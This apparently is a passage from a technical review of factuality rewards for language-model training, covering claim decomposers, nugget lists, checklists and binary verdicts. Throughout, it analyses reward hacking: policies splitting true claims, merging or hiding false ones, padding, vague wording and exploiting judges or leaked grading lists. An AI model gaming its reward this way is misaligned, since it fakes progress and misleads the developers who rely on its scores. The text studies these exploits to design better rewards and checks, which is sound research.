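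Safe material is easier to find for factual answers, however. Sub-steps in a solution have to look like part of the solution, and a format rule can exclude everything after the answer. But excluding true but off-topic claims from a biography requires judging whether they are relevant.

The worst-step remedy suits mathematics because one wrong step usually ruins everything that depends on it. Most facts in a biography don't depend on each other, yet if the reward were the minimum over claims, a wrong medal year would lower it as much as an invented career. Known answers are also harder to supply for biographies. Cheng and colleagues needed them for only 800 problems, but a biography has no short answer to compare with a key, so people would have to check whole texts.

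Researchers would also find a failure harder to notice in factuality training than in mathematics. In the mathematics experiments, rewards rose while accuracy on problems with known answers fell, sometimes to nearly zero. Factuality researchers usually measure progress with another claim-level score, and padding that raises the reward can raise that score too.

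## Whether the decomposer should be independent of the graded model

One way to prevent these failures is to have a separate model split the answer into claims. Most factuality rewards already work this way, but the decomposer can be only partly independent of the graded model.

### Four kinds of independence

| Property of the decomposer | Exploit it removes |
|---|---|
| It has its own weights | Updates to the policy no longer change how the decomposer splits the next answer |
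| It belongs to a different model family | Gaps peculiar to the policy's own family no longer go unnoticed |
| It never trains on the reward being optimised | The decomposer can't learn to split truths and merge errors |
| It ignores boundaries that the policy writes | Extra tags and missing blank lines no longer change the count |

Existing systems have some of these properties and lack others. The decomposer that Chen and colleagues used in training has its own weights, stays fixed and works from plain prose, but it is a Llama model, like the policy. The reward model of Rahman and colleagues also had its own weights, but it followed the policy's tags, so the policy could both inflate and merge its steps.

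Giving the decomposer separate weights from the graded model doesn't help much if both are trained on the same reward. If an answer contains six true claims and four false ones, a decomposer rewarded for factual precision could split each true claim in two and merge the false ones into one. This would raise the score from 60 to 92 percent (12 of 13 claims) without changing the answer.

A decomposer can ignore the policy's markers and still depend on the policy. *PRPO* (2026) divides mathematical solutions at points where the policy's uncertainty about the next token spikes. It takes the k largest spikes that are far enough apart, so writing the word "Step" more often doesn't add segments. But the spikes come from the policy's probabilities, which training changes. The paper reports that the spikes became more pronounced during training and treats this as a sign of reliability. More pronounced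 spikes make the boundaries easier to find, but they don't show that the boundaries stay where an outside reader would put them.

### When the policy splits its own answer

A policy that writes its own claim list controls T, the denominator of factual precision. It can list two claims directly, without finding a wording that leads another model to split a sentence in two.

Training can collapse when a policy supplies the standard for its own reward. In one experiment, Rahman and colleagues treated the majority answer among 16 of the policy's solutions as the correct one. At first, training kept pace with training on known answers, but it collapsed after 150 steps, when the policy had learned to give the same wrong answer every time. Their policy supplied an answer key rather than a claim list, but training could reinforce a convenient claim list in a similar way.

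Self-decomposition has practical advantages. A policy that extracts and verifies claims itself needs no second model. Chen and colleagues ran extraction and verification on 32 H100 GPUs, in addition to the 40 they used for training and generating answers. Wen and colleagues also value having a judge that is always the current version of the policy, but in their results this gave Llama only a small advantage over a frozen copy, and Qwen none.

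Another possible advantage of having the policy decompose its own answer is that it knows what it meant. If the answer says "she won it in 1951", the policy may know which prize "it" refers to, while an outside decomposer has to guess. But the reader has to guess too, so resolving the ambiguity in the policy's favour can overstate how clear the answer is. Knowing the intended meaning can also hide mistakes. *DecMetrics* (2025) warns that a decomposer may change a false claim into a true one, which raises the score even though the answer still contains the error. For example, a policy that knows the botanist Ilse Marrant won her medal in 1953 but writes 1951 could easily list the correct year when decomposing the answer.

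### Shared blind spots

The evidence that models favour their own outputs comes from judges that grade whole answers, not from decomposers. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found that every image-and-text model it tested favoured its own outputs to some degree. In nine of the twelve pairings of different Qwen-based models, the judge also favoured the other model's outputs.

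Other results are less uniform. In *Play Favorites* (2025), GPT, Claude and Mistral models mostly showed little or no bias towards themselves, while Llama models gave low faithfulness scores, particularly to their own answers. The bias is also hard to measure. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a model that writes better answers than a weak rival will be right to prefer its own every time.

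*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) separates deserved from undeserved self-preference in LLM judges. When stronger models preferred their own answers, those answers were often better. Harmful self-preference, where a judge prefers its own wrong answer, persisted mainly on questions the judge was bad at answering. Letting the judge reason at length before giving its verdict reduced this harmful preference.

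This is a good reason to want an independent verifier, but a weaker one to want an independent decomposer, because a decomposer can list "she was born in Ghent" without knowing whether it is true. A decomposer is more likely to miss a claim because of the form of the sentence. If a model treats "after her dismissal from the herbarium" as background, it may omit the dismissal from the claim list whoever wrote the sentence. Using a decomposer from a different model family helps only if it tends to miss different claims, and it may not. Three of the four language models that Tran and colleagues tested lost around a sixth of the names, dates and numbers in news text.

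### A fixed decomposer is a fixed target

If the policy splits its own answers into claims, how it splits them can change with every update. The score may then rise because the answers have improved or because the policy splits them differently. A frozen decomposer removes this ambiguity because it splits the same text the same way throughout training, apart from random variation.

But an outside decomposer also has stable patterns that the policy can exploit. It mostly follows the structure of the text, so sentence breaks and the order of details still affect its list of claims. Outside scorers in a related kind of training have the same weakness. *Copying Is Not Grounding* found that policies rewarded for staying faithful to their sources raised their scores by copying from them, and that common defences only moved the exploit elsewhere.

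Using several fixed decomposers makes the target harder to hit. In the notation introduced earlier, b is the amount by which a decomposer's habits raise or lower the score for a given wording. If each reward comes from one of m decomposers chosen at random, the expected shift is

(b₁ + b₂ + … + bₘ) / m

Two drafts of the sentence about John Nash could differ by half a point under FActScore's decomposer. If three other decomposers each gave both drafts the same score, the expected gap across all four would be about 0.13. The effect of a bias shared by all four would not shrink.

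### Independence from the verifier

The same model often both extracts and verifies claims. Chen and colleagues used Llama-3.3-70B for both in training. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses GPT-OSS-120B for both, and sets the main part of the reward to 1 only if every claim passes. That rule removes most of the incentive to move boundaries, but an assertion the extractor leaves out still can't fail. A separate verifier wouldn't catch the omission, since it checks only the claims it receives.

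Some researchers go further and train the decomposer to suit its verifier. Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, did this with Dynamic Decomposition, or DyDecomp. The language models that split and verify claims stay frozen. A small network with 4.73 million parameters decides whether to split each claim in two, and continues until it leaves every remaining claim alone. The verifier's confidence in a claim c is

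C(c) = |P(true) − P(false)|

and the reward for a split is the average confidence in the parts minus the confidence in the whole. Lu and colleagues chose this measure because newly created claims have no human labels, and because confidence correlated strongly with accuracy (0.88). They also found that verifiers differ in the size of claim they handle most confidently. With retrieved evidence, Llama-3-8B did best on claims with one piece of information, and a fine-tuned T5 model on claims with four.

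However, a verifier can be confident and wrong. Suppose it gives a half-true compound claim a 0.95 probability of being true, so its confidence is 0.90. Scored separately, the true half gets 0.97 and the false half 0.35, for confidences of 0.94 and 0.30. Splitting the claim would expose the error, but it lowers the average confidence from 0.90 to 0.62, for a reward of −0.28. The decomposer therefore learns to leave such claims whole.

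Lu and colleagues report average gains of 0.07 in confidence and 0.12 in accuracy, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The accuracy gain applies only to claims from PerplexityAI, a chatbot that cites sources. On ChatGPT's claims, they describe large gains in confidence but negligible gains in accuracy, and acknowledge that the system over-optimised for confidence. In their main comparison with other decomposers, which uses Llama-3-8B as the verifier, the results for claims with four pieces of information each are worse than that description suggests.

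| Claims from | Verifier receives | Confidence, FActScore's prompt | Confidence, DyDecomp | Accuracy, FActScore's prompt | Accuracy, DyDecomp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | evidence | 0.616 | 0.644 | 0.844 | 0.652 |
| ChatGPT | worked examples | 0.731 | 0.824 | 0.835 | 0.750 |
| ChatGPT | claim only | 0.553 | 0.583 | 0.809 | 0.509 |
| PerplexityAI | evidence | 0.622 | 0.633 | 0.483 | 0.664 |
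| PerplexityAI | worked examples | 0.755 | 0.823 | 0.392 | 0.464 |
| PerplexityAI | claim only | 0.543 | 0.544 | 0.378 | 0.421 |

Confidence rose in every row, while accuracy fell on ChatGPT's claims and rose on PerplexityAI's. A more lenient verifier would explain both changes. Several other decomposers in the study have exactly the same accuracy, 0.835 on the ChatGPT claims and 0.392 on the PerplexityAI claims. A verifier that rejected every claim would get these scores if 83.5 percent of the ChatGPT claims and 39.2 percent of the PerplexityAI claims were false. Accepting more claims would then lower accuracy on ChatGPT's claims and raise it on PerplexityAI's. DyDecomp was also very lenient in the later test on long Copilot answers, where it caught only 8 percent of the unsupported ones.

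*Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* keeps the link to the verifier but adds human labels. Its decomposer, Llama-3.1-8B, first imitates 13,700 decompositions by a model fifty times larger. Reinforcement learning on 2,300 labelled passages follows, with equal weight on output format, a checklist of claim quality and the term

1 − (p − ℓ)²

where p is the geometric mean of the verifier's probabilities for the parts, and ℓ is 1 if the passage is supported and 0 if it isn't. For the half-true compound, ℓ is 0. Leaving it whole earns 0.10 and splitting it earns 0.66, so this reward favours exposing the error.

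The trained decomposer's macro-F1 (the mean of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported texts) averaged 71.75 percent over six test settings, compared with 69.17 percent for the same model and prompt without training and 65.91 percent for DyDecomp. In a version trained with only the format and verifier rewards, macro-F1 rose from 67.5 to 72.7 percent on PerplexityAI sentences, which resemble the training data, but fell from 68.6 to 64.9 percent on FELM, a set of ChatGPT answers to general-knowledge questions. So part of what the decomposer learned from its verifier didn't carry over to other text.

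The full version's gains don't seem to come only from fitting its own verifier. When the researchers replaced that verifier with ClearCheck-8B, the trained decomposer beat the untrained one by an average of 4.4 points, up from 2.6. But absolute scores were lower, and on the long Copilot answers the trained decomposer did 6 points worse than the untrained one. Of the six settings, those answers are probably the closest to what a policy would write if rewarded for detail.

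A decomposer that learns which claims its verifier can easily check can also reach the right verdict with a poor claim list. *DecomposeRL* (2026) gives the example of atomic questions unrelated to the claim, and therefore trains its decomposer on seven combined rewards. The quality of the list matters even more when the verdicts on individual claims become a policy's reward, because training reinforces whatever earns credit under the list.

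### One scorer for training, another for evaluation

As a partial safeguard, Chen and colleagues used different versions of VeriScore for training and final evaluation. Their fast version, which runs on Llama-3.3-70B, supplied the reward. For the evaluation they used the original, which extracts claims with a fine-tuned Mistral model and verifies them with a fine-tuned Llama 3 model. They also changed the judge of overall quality, from Llama-3.1-8B in training to GPT-4o in evaluation. They describe the change of scorer as "partial evidence" that the policy hadn't overfitted to one version of VeriScore.

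Precision on the test sets rose by 23.1 points under the Mistral extractor. This is useful but limited evidence that the policy had not found wordings that only Llama-3.3-70B split favourably, because much of the gain should then have disappeared when the extractor changed.

But both extractors follow VeriScore's design, so padding and vagueness can raise both scores. When Chen and colleagues trained a policy with a detail bonus and no judge, the original VeriScore did not detect the padding, but GPT-4o's preferences pointed to it. Human checks could have covered more, but Chen and colleagues considered them too expensive, citing an estimate of $4 per answer. They acknowledge that the policy may have learned quirks of the VeriScore pipeline.

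*MEMENTO* (2026), which trains agents to work through long texts, uses separate judges for training and evaluation for the same reason. In early experiments, the policy often exploited the training judge. The researchers now screen answers for hedging, ambiguity, special tokens and excessive length before the training judge, Qwen3-14B, grades them, and they use the much larger Qwen3-235B for evaluation. Both judges are Qwen models, so this arrangement too could miss a weakness they share.

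### The missing experiment

No published study appears to compare a policy's decomposition of its own answers with an independent decomposition of the same answers, or to measure self-preference in decomposers. *OpenFActScore* uses a method close to the one such a study would need. It has four open models split the same biographies into claims and compares those claims with human-corrected lists. However, it measures only textual similarity, which doesn't show whether the differences favour the biography's author.

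Wen and colleagues change more than the decomposer when they compare judges. Llama wrote far fewer correct facts with Qwen as its judge than when it judged itself. Qwen, however, wrote more correct facts with Llama as its judge, averaging 20.8 per biography compared with 17.5 when it judged itself, and its average FActScore was almost the same (66.6 and 66.8 percent). The effect seems to depend more on which model does the judging than on whether the judge is a different model from the one it grades.

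A direct test would train the same policy with the same prompts, verifier and reward formula, and change only the decomposer. The decomposer could be the current policy, a frozen copy of it, a different model from the same family, or a model from another family. Comparing these four would separate most of the possible causes. Each needs several training runs, because with only one run each, a difference between them could be due to chance.

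The researchers would track the number of claims per answer, the amount of information in each claim, and the share of the text that produces no claims. People would also have to judge the accuracy of whole answers, because automatic verdicts are unreliable when they reject claims. In the audit by Amatya and colleagues, among claims on which both annotators agreed, VeriScore was correct on 97 percent of those it accepted but only 65 percent of those it rejected.

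If a policy splits its own answers into claims, researchers could use an older saved copy of it to check whether a change in score comes from its writing or its splitting. Suppose the policy's score rises from 0.60 to 0.72 during training. If the old copy splits the new answers and they score 0.66, half of the gain comes from the new answers and half from the new way of splitting them.

Self-preference needs a comparison that cancels out both the quality of the answers and the general leniency of a decomposer. Let s(D, A) be the precision when model D splits the answers of model A, always with the same verifier. The self-preference of models 1 and 2, taken together, is

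[s(1, 1) − s(2, 1)] − [s(1, 2) − s(2, 2)]

If model 1's splits score 0.06 higher than model 2's on model 1's answers, but only 0.02 higher on model 2's answers, the difference is 0.04. If model 1 were lenient but had no self-preference, the difference would be zero.

### Checks during training

Developers can check an existing set-up without running this experiment, most simply by scoring the same answers with several decomposers of different designs. The warning sign is a gain that appears with the decomposer used in training but not with the others. *MedScore* (2025) compared decomposers in this way on medical answers. FActScore's decomposer and MedScore's own found claims in all 300 answers from one chatbot, while VeriScore found none in 44 of them. On a second set, VeriScore found no claims in 54 percent of the answers, compared with 10 percent for MedScore and 0 percent for FActScore.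 A policy trained with VeriScore could drift towards text in which VeriScore finds no claims, and VeriScore's precision wouldn't show how much of the text went unchecked.

Another check is to rewrite answers without changing their meaning, once by joining neighbouring sentences and once by giving each fact its own sentence, and then score them again. Someone has to confirm that no fact changed, because a language model asked to rephrase a text may also correct it. The change in score matters most relative to the spread of rewards within a training group. If rewriting moves a score by 0.10 and drafts of the same answer typically differ by 0.12, much of the training signal could come from segmentation.

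The number of claims per hundred words is easy to track throughout training. When Amatya and colleagues retrained a small model with *FactAlign*'s method, the average answer shrank from 705 to 593 words, while claim density rose from 7.7 to 10.0 per hundred words. The increase doesn't prove gaming, because the answers also became less repetitive (the share that repeated a sentence at least three times fell from 33 to 19 percent) and F1@100 fell from 0.428 to 0.401. But a 30 percent change is large enough to justify reading the answers. A fall in density would also justify reading them, since bundling and vague wording would both cause one.

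## Scoring against units that the response cannot change

The checks in the previous section look for signs of gaming in a score that still depends on the answer's own claims. An evaluator can remove that dependence either by choosing the units in advance, from the question, a reference text or a fixed passage, or by giving the whole answer a single verdict.

Suppose an evaluator lists five facts that a biography of the botanist Ilse Marrant should contain: she was Belgian, she was a botanist, she was born in Bruges, she catalogued the orchids of Java, and she won the Royal Garden Medal in 1953. The invented biography used earlier had a precision of 0.75 or 0.5, depending on the decomposer. Against this list it scores 3/5 with either decomposer, because it gets the birthplace and the year of the medal wrong. Splitting its true claims, repeating them or adding facts about orchids leaves the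 score at 3/5. But inventing a marriage or a prison sentence also leaves the score unchanged, since neither is on the list.

### Nuggets and a length allowance

Fixed lists are older than the language models they are now used to grade. In 2003, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was preparing to test systems on questions such as "Who is Christopher Reeve?" at its Text Retrieval Conference, TREC. *Evaluating Answers to Definition Questions*, by Voorhees, describes the pilot study. For each question, an assessor read every system's response and a definition written by the question's author, then listed the relevant facts, or *nuggets*. A fact qualified if the assessor could decide, yes or no, whether a response contained it. The assessor marked some nuggets as vital, then looked for each nugget in each response, counting a repeated nugget only once.

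This measured recall, the share of vital nuggets that a response contained. Measuring precision required counting everything in the response, which assessors found unworkable in a trial. Voorhees illustrates the difficulty by asking how many concepts are in "stars on Sunday in ABC's remake of 'Rear Window'". Recall alone was not enough, because a system could get a perfect score by returning the entire document collection.

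NIST therefore used length in place of the claim count. A response had an allowance of 100 characters, not counting spaces, for each nugget it matched, vital or not. With m matched nuggets and a length of L characters, precision was

P = min(1, 100m / L)

The final score combined it with the recall R:

F = (β² + 1)PR / (β²P + R)

A larger β gives recall more weight. The pilot used 5, and Voorhees reports a value of 3 in *Overview of the TREC 2004 Question Answering Track*.

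In the pilot's example, a response about Reeve matched two of the three vital nuggets and one optional nugget, so its recall was 2/3 and its allowance was 300 characters. Padding beyond the allowance always lowers the score, but not by much. With β = 3, a response with those matches scores 0.69 at 300 characters, 0.65 at 600 and 0.43 at 3,000.

The formula penalizes guessing even less. If the 300-character response adds a 100-character guess at the missing vital nugget, a correct guess raises the score to 1 and a wrong one lowers it to 0.67. The guess raises the expected score if it has more than about a 5 percent chance of being right. This hardly mattered for the pilot's systems, which retrieved fragments of existing text. But a language model can invent its guesses, and the formula penalizes a false sentence no more than a true, unlisted one of the same length.

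### Automated lists, 2024 to 2026

*The Great Nugget Recall* (Pradeep, Campos and colleagues, 2025) automates both steps for TREC's 2024 track on answers written from retrieved documents. GPT-4o reads documents related to the question and builds a list of up to 30 nuggets, labels each one "vital" or "okay", and keeps the top 20. It then marks each nugget as supported, partly supported or not supported by the answer. The main score is the share of vital nuggets that the answer fully supports. A limit of 400 words replaces the length formula, so padding carries no penalty beyond using up some of those words.

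The automatic scores ranked whole systems much as human assessors did. Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.89 when assessors had edited the automatic lists and 0.73 when they had written their own. But when Pradeep and colleagues compared the systems' answers one question at a time, the average τ fell to between 0.36 and 0.54. Per-question agreement matters more for training because group-relative reinforcement learning compares answers to the same question. Keeping the human-edited lists and automating only the matching raised the per-question average for vital nuggets from 0.49 to 0.66, which means that much of the disagreement came from the lists.

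The 2025 track linked the nuggets more closely to the question. Language models broke each request into at most ten sub-questions, people reviewed them, and the organisers matched the nuggets to them (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026, *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*). A separate check compared every sentence of an answer with the document it cited. *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (2026) describes a related track that combined the two kinds of measure by taking the harmonic mean of nugget coverage and sentence support. Coverage is scored against a fixed list, but support is scored on sentences whose boundaries the graded model chose.

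Readers may also prefer a report that covers less of a list. *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026* (Zendel, Ran and colleagues, 2026) describes reports of up to 1,024 words submitted to the 2026 track. When NIST's assessors compared whole reports, they favoured a run built on an open-weight model despite its lower coverage. On a second set of topics, where the assessors used nuggets as a guide, a run with longer reports did better. The topics changed along with the instructions, so the guide may not be the only reason.

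A graded model can't change a fixed list, but it may learn to predict one. In *Insider Knowledge*, Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026) tested an extreme case by giving their report-writing system, Crucible, the assessors' own nuggets and letting it discard any sentence that the automatic grader's prompts would reject. Crucible then scored between 0.97 and 0.99 on all four measures, including nugget recall and citation support. When the researchers compared one of these reports with an ordinary Crucible report on the same topic, they couldn't agree on which had more relevant facts. They therefore recommend keeping the lists and the grader's prompts secret. Training against a list gradually reveals it through the scores, so an evaluator would need to test the trained model on different questions with hidden lists.

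### Checklists as rewards

In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a team at Baidu based part of a training reward on a fixed checklist of claims drawn from the model's existing knowledge. For each question, they sampled eight answers from the base model, the version before any fine-tuning, and extracted the claims. They kept the claims that a verifier found to be supported by a copy of Wikipedia, and removed duplicates and unimportant items. For the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, the checklists averaged 11 items, selected from about 38 supported claims per question.

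During training, another model marks each item as consistent with the policy's answer, contradicted by it or missing from it. If c, x and m are the three counts, the two checklist rewards are

recall = c / (c + x + m)

precision = c / (c + x)

The denominator of the recall reward is the length of the list. The denominator of the precision reward depends on which items the answer addresses, but not on how many claims it uses to address them.

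Neither reward detects a false claim about something the list doesn't cover. Li and colleagues therefore add a truthfulness reward, but the graded model can still raise it by splitting claims. An extractor divides the answer into claims, a reward model trained on the base model's verified claims scores each from 0 to 1, and the reward is the average score. In the best configuration, this average has half the factual weight and each checklist reward has a quarter. Even if the reward model scored every claim correctly, splitting each true claim in the earlier ten-claim answer in two would raise the average from 0.60 to 0.75. The total would rise by 0.075, while both checklist rewards would stay the same.

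The table shows what each part contributed in training the 14-billion-parameter base model. LongWiki is a set of questions from HalluLens, for which recall reaches its maximum at 32 supported claims. The win rate is how often GPT-4.1 preferred the trained model's answer to the base model's on LongFact, judging by factuality and comprehensiveness.

| Reward | FActScore (%) | LongWiki precision (%) | LongWiki recall (%) | Win rate (%) |
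|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 46.8 | 43.5 | 66.1 | – |
| FActScore | 54.8 | 47.3 | 53.2 | 54.7 |
| Checklist only | 48.8 | 42.4 | 67.8 | 95.0 |
| Truthfulness only | 69.6 | 72.4 | 36.9 | 36.8 |
| Checklist and truthfulness | 61.2 | 55.2 | 68.1 | 94.6 |

The checklist made the judge favor the answers much more but barely changed their accuracy. Nearly all of the gain in precision came from the truthfulness reward, which by itself cut recall almost in half. Combining the two did well on both precision and recall, so the checklist mainly stopped the policy from saying less. FActScore and LongWiki precision also divide by the number of claims in the answer, so they can't be used to tell whether segmentation produced part of the gain.

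The paper's sample answers about the lawyer Amal Clooney suggest that an instruction-tuned model still pads its answers after training. The trained model gives the right birth date, Oxford college and American law school, all of which it got wrong before training. It also writes that she "often speaks at international forums, conferences, and universities" and collaborates with "international legal bodies". A truthfulness reward averaged over claims would favour such sentences.

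Li and colleagues tried a variant that applies the truthfulness reward only to claims the checklist doesn't cover, which leaves fewer claims to split or pad. The variant did slightly worse on most measures, and its win rate on Factory, a set of hard prompts, fell from 65.5 to 56.2 percent. They attribute this to gaps in the checklists. The reward for a true claim missing from the checklist still depends on the estimate of the reward model, which was right about 83 percent of the time on a balanced test set.

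The full reward includes a length penalty to stop answers from growing without limit. The penalty starts at 850 tokens (words or pieces of words) and rises steadily to a full point at 2,048. It depends only on length, so it applies equally to necessary explanation and filler. An answer of about 1,450 tokens loses half a point, while covering the whole checklist earns only a quarter of a point through the recall reward. When a question needs a long answer, the policy therefore gains more by cutting correct detail than by including it.

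### Rating the same fixed sentences

When a policy states its confidence in each sentence it writes, an evaluator can hold the sentences constant by giving every model the same text to rate. Zhang and colleagues do this in *iterative tagging*, one of their two tests of LoVeC. A base model writes the answer. Each model under test then receives that text one sentence at a time, along with its own earlier ratings, and scores each new sentence from 0 to 10. In the other test, *free-form tagging*, described earlier, each model rates sentences it wrote itself.

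Every model therefore rates the same sentences, with the same errors and the same facts bundled together. A model can't make its ratings match the sentences' accuracy better by writing sentences that are easier to rate. The scores still depend on how the base model divided its text, but that division is the same for every model.

Iterative tagging can't show what a model does when it writes freely. Zhang and colleagues say that one advantage of reinforcement learning is that the model can revise its content to improve calibration. It might do that by leaving out a doubtful date, or by bundling doubtful facts as described earlier. A model that had learned to bundle could still score very well when tagging sentences it didn't write.

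Suppose training lowers the average squared error from 0.17 to 0.10 on the model's own answers, but only from 0.17 to 0.14 on fixed sentences. Part of the improvement on its own answers might then come from writing sentences that are easier to rate. Models may also judge their own text more accurately than other text, so someone would have to read the answers to find out whether the sentences had become easier to rate.

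### One verdict for the whole answer

A reward can also work without a list of claims. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), a different group from Chen and colleagues at Meta, use a binary retrieval-augmented reward. Before training, they save up to ten relevant web pages for each prompt. During training, the verifier, Qwen3-32B, checks the whole answer against eight passages from those pages. The answer earns 0 if any part of it contradicts the passages and 1 otherwise, including when it says "I don't know". This scoring was two to four times faster than using VeriScore as the reward.

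As with any all-or-nothing rule, splitting claims doesn't change the score here, and adding truisms can't offset an error. But the verifier only checks whether the passages contradict the answer. If the policy invents a prize for Ilse Marrant that none of the passages mention, the answer can still score 1, whereas VeriScore would count the claim as unsupported.

The table gives results for Qwen3-8B. AlpacaEval measures how often a language-model judge prefers the model's answers to ordinary requests, adjusted for length.

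| Training | Wrong claims in biographies (%) | Wrong claims on varied topics (%) | AlpacaEval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2 | 47.6 | 54.7 |
| Preference pairs chosen by VeriScore | 66.9 | 39.8 | 53.0 |
| VeriScore as the reward | 51.7 | 29.5 | 42.2 |
| Binary reward | 45.8 | 29.2 | 53.9 |

The binary reward reduced errors at least as much as VeriScore did, with almost no loss on AlpacaEval. The average biography shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but correct claims only fell from 8.8 to 8.6, so incorrect claims fell from about 21 to 5. A different model, GPT-4.1, extracted the claims for this evaluation, and the policy had no direct incentive to write in ways that would influence claim extraction. Segmentation is therefore unlikely to explain the whole drop, although vaguer wording could account for some of it.

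Two features of the experiment favour the binary reward. As described, the VeriScore baseline has no quality judge like the one the Meta team added to prevent padding. Chen, Asai and colleagues also stopped training when a checkpoint lost more than 10 percent on any general benchmark, which partly explains why quality was preserved.

Their comparisons with other rewards show that removing the claim list is not enough. When the same verifier rated whole answers from 0 to 10, the policy exploited the verifier's preference for certain styles. Turning VeriScore into a pass or fail at 50 percent lowered answer quality. When the reward was the share of claims that the documents didn't contradict, the policy wrote correct but less relevant statements. Only combining a whole-answer judgement with a strict pass or fail avoided these problems.

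The reward worked only with a strong enough *KL penalty*, which keeps the policy close to the original model. In one experiment with a weak penalty, the policy wrote very short answers that contained no errors because they contained almost no information. Tripling the penalty prevented this. The reward gives no credit for detail, so the policy has to stay close to the original model to preserve it.

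One verdict per answer also gives the policy little to learn from. If all the drafts for a prompt score 0, or all score 1, group-relative training gets no signal from them. Suppose a draft has 30 independent claims, each 90 percent likely to be true, and the verifier catches every error. The draft has a 4 percent chance of passing, and about 71 percent of groups of eight such drafts would have none that pass. If the claims were as unreliable as those in the untrained model's biographies, a full-length draft would almost never pass. Only drafts that said much less, or whose errors the verifier missed, would earn the reward.

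For short questions, declining to answer can serve the reader. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, the trained model declined 55 percent of the time, and wrong answers fell from 71.2 to 26.8 percent of questions. Accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 22.3 to 40.2 percent. When the researchers told it to guess anyway, it was as accurate as before training, so training had not erased its knowledge of the answers. In a long biography, though, the same caution can lead the model to omit a useful fact because it assigns that fact only a 90 percent probability of being true.

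### Errors per claim and errors per answer

An evaluator who doesn't want to train on a single verdict per answer can still report the share of answers with at least one error alongside the share of claims that are wrong. Adding truisms, splitting true claims or merging false ones lowers the share of wrong claims without changing the share of answers with an error. Writing less tends to lower the latter, because a short answer has fewer chances to be wrong.

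The two figures also show how errors are distributed. Suppose 100 answers contain ten claims each, and 50 of the 1,000 claims are wrong, so the error rate per claim is 5 percent. If 50 answers have one error each, half of the answers are unreliable. If five answers are wrong throughout, the other 95 are entirely correct, and the developer has a different problem to fix.

Besides the drop in errors per claim described earlier, OpenAI reports in the GPT-5 system card that 4.8 percent of gpt-5-thinking's answers had at least one major error, compared with 22.0 percent of o3's. Padding alone can't explain this improvement, because it wouldn't have changed the share of answers with an error. Shorter answers can't explain much of it either, since the number of correct claims per answer fell only slightly.

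gpt-5-thinking's error rates are similar, at 4.5 percent per claim and 4.8 percent per answer, but the per-claim rate includes minor errors and the per-answer rate counts only major ones. The similarity therefore doesn't mean that the errors are concentrated in a few answers. At 4.5 percent per claim, an answer with seven or eight independent claims would have about a 29 percent chance of containing an error. Reporting both rates for all errors, and again for major errors only, would show how errors are distributed across answers.

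Vague wording can lower both figures at once, and so can false details that the extractor drops or the verifier accepts. The number of correct claims per answer helps detect vague wording that replaces facts the model used to state correctly. It doesn't help when the vague wording replaces errors, because those never counted as correct.
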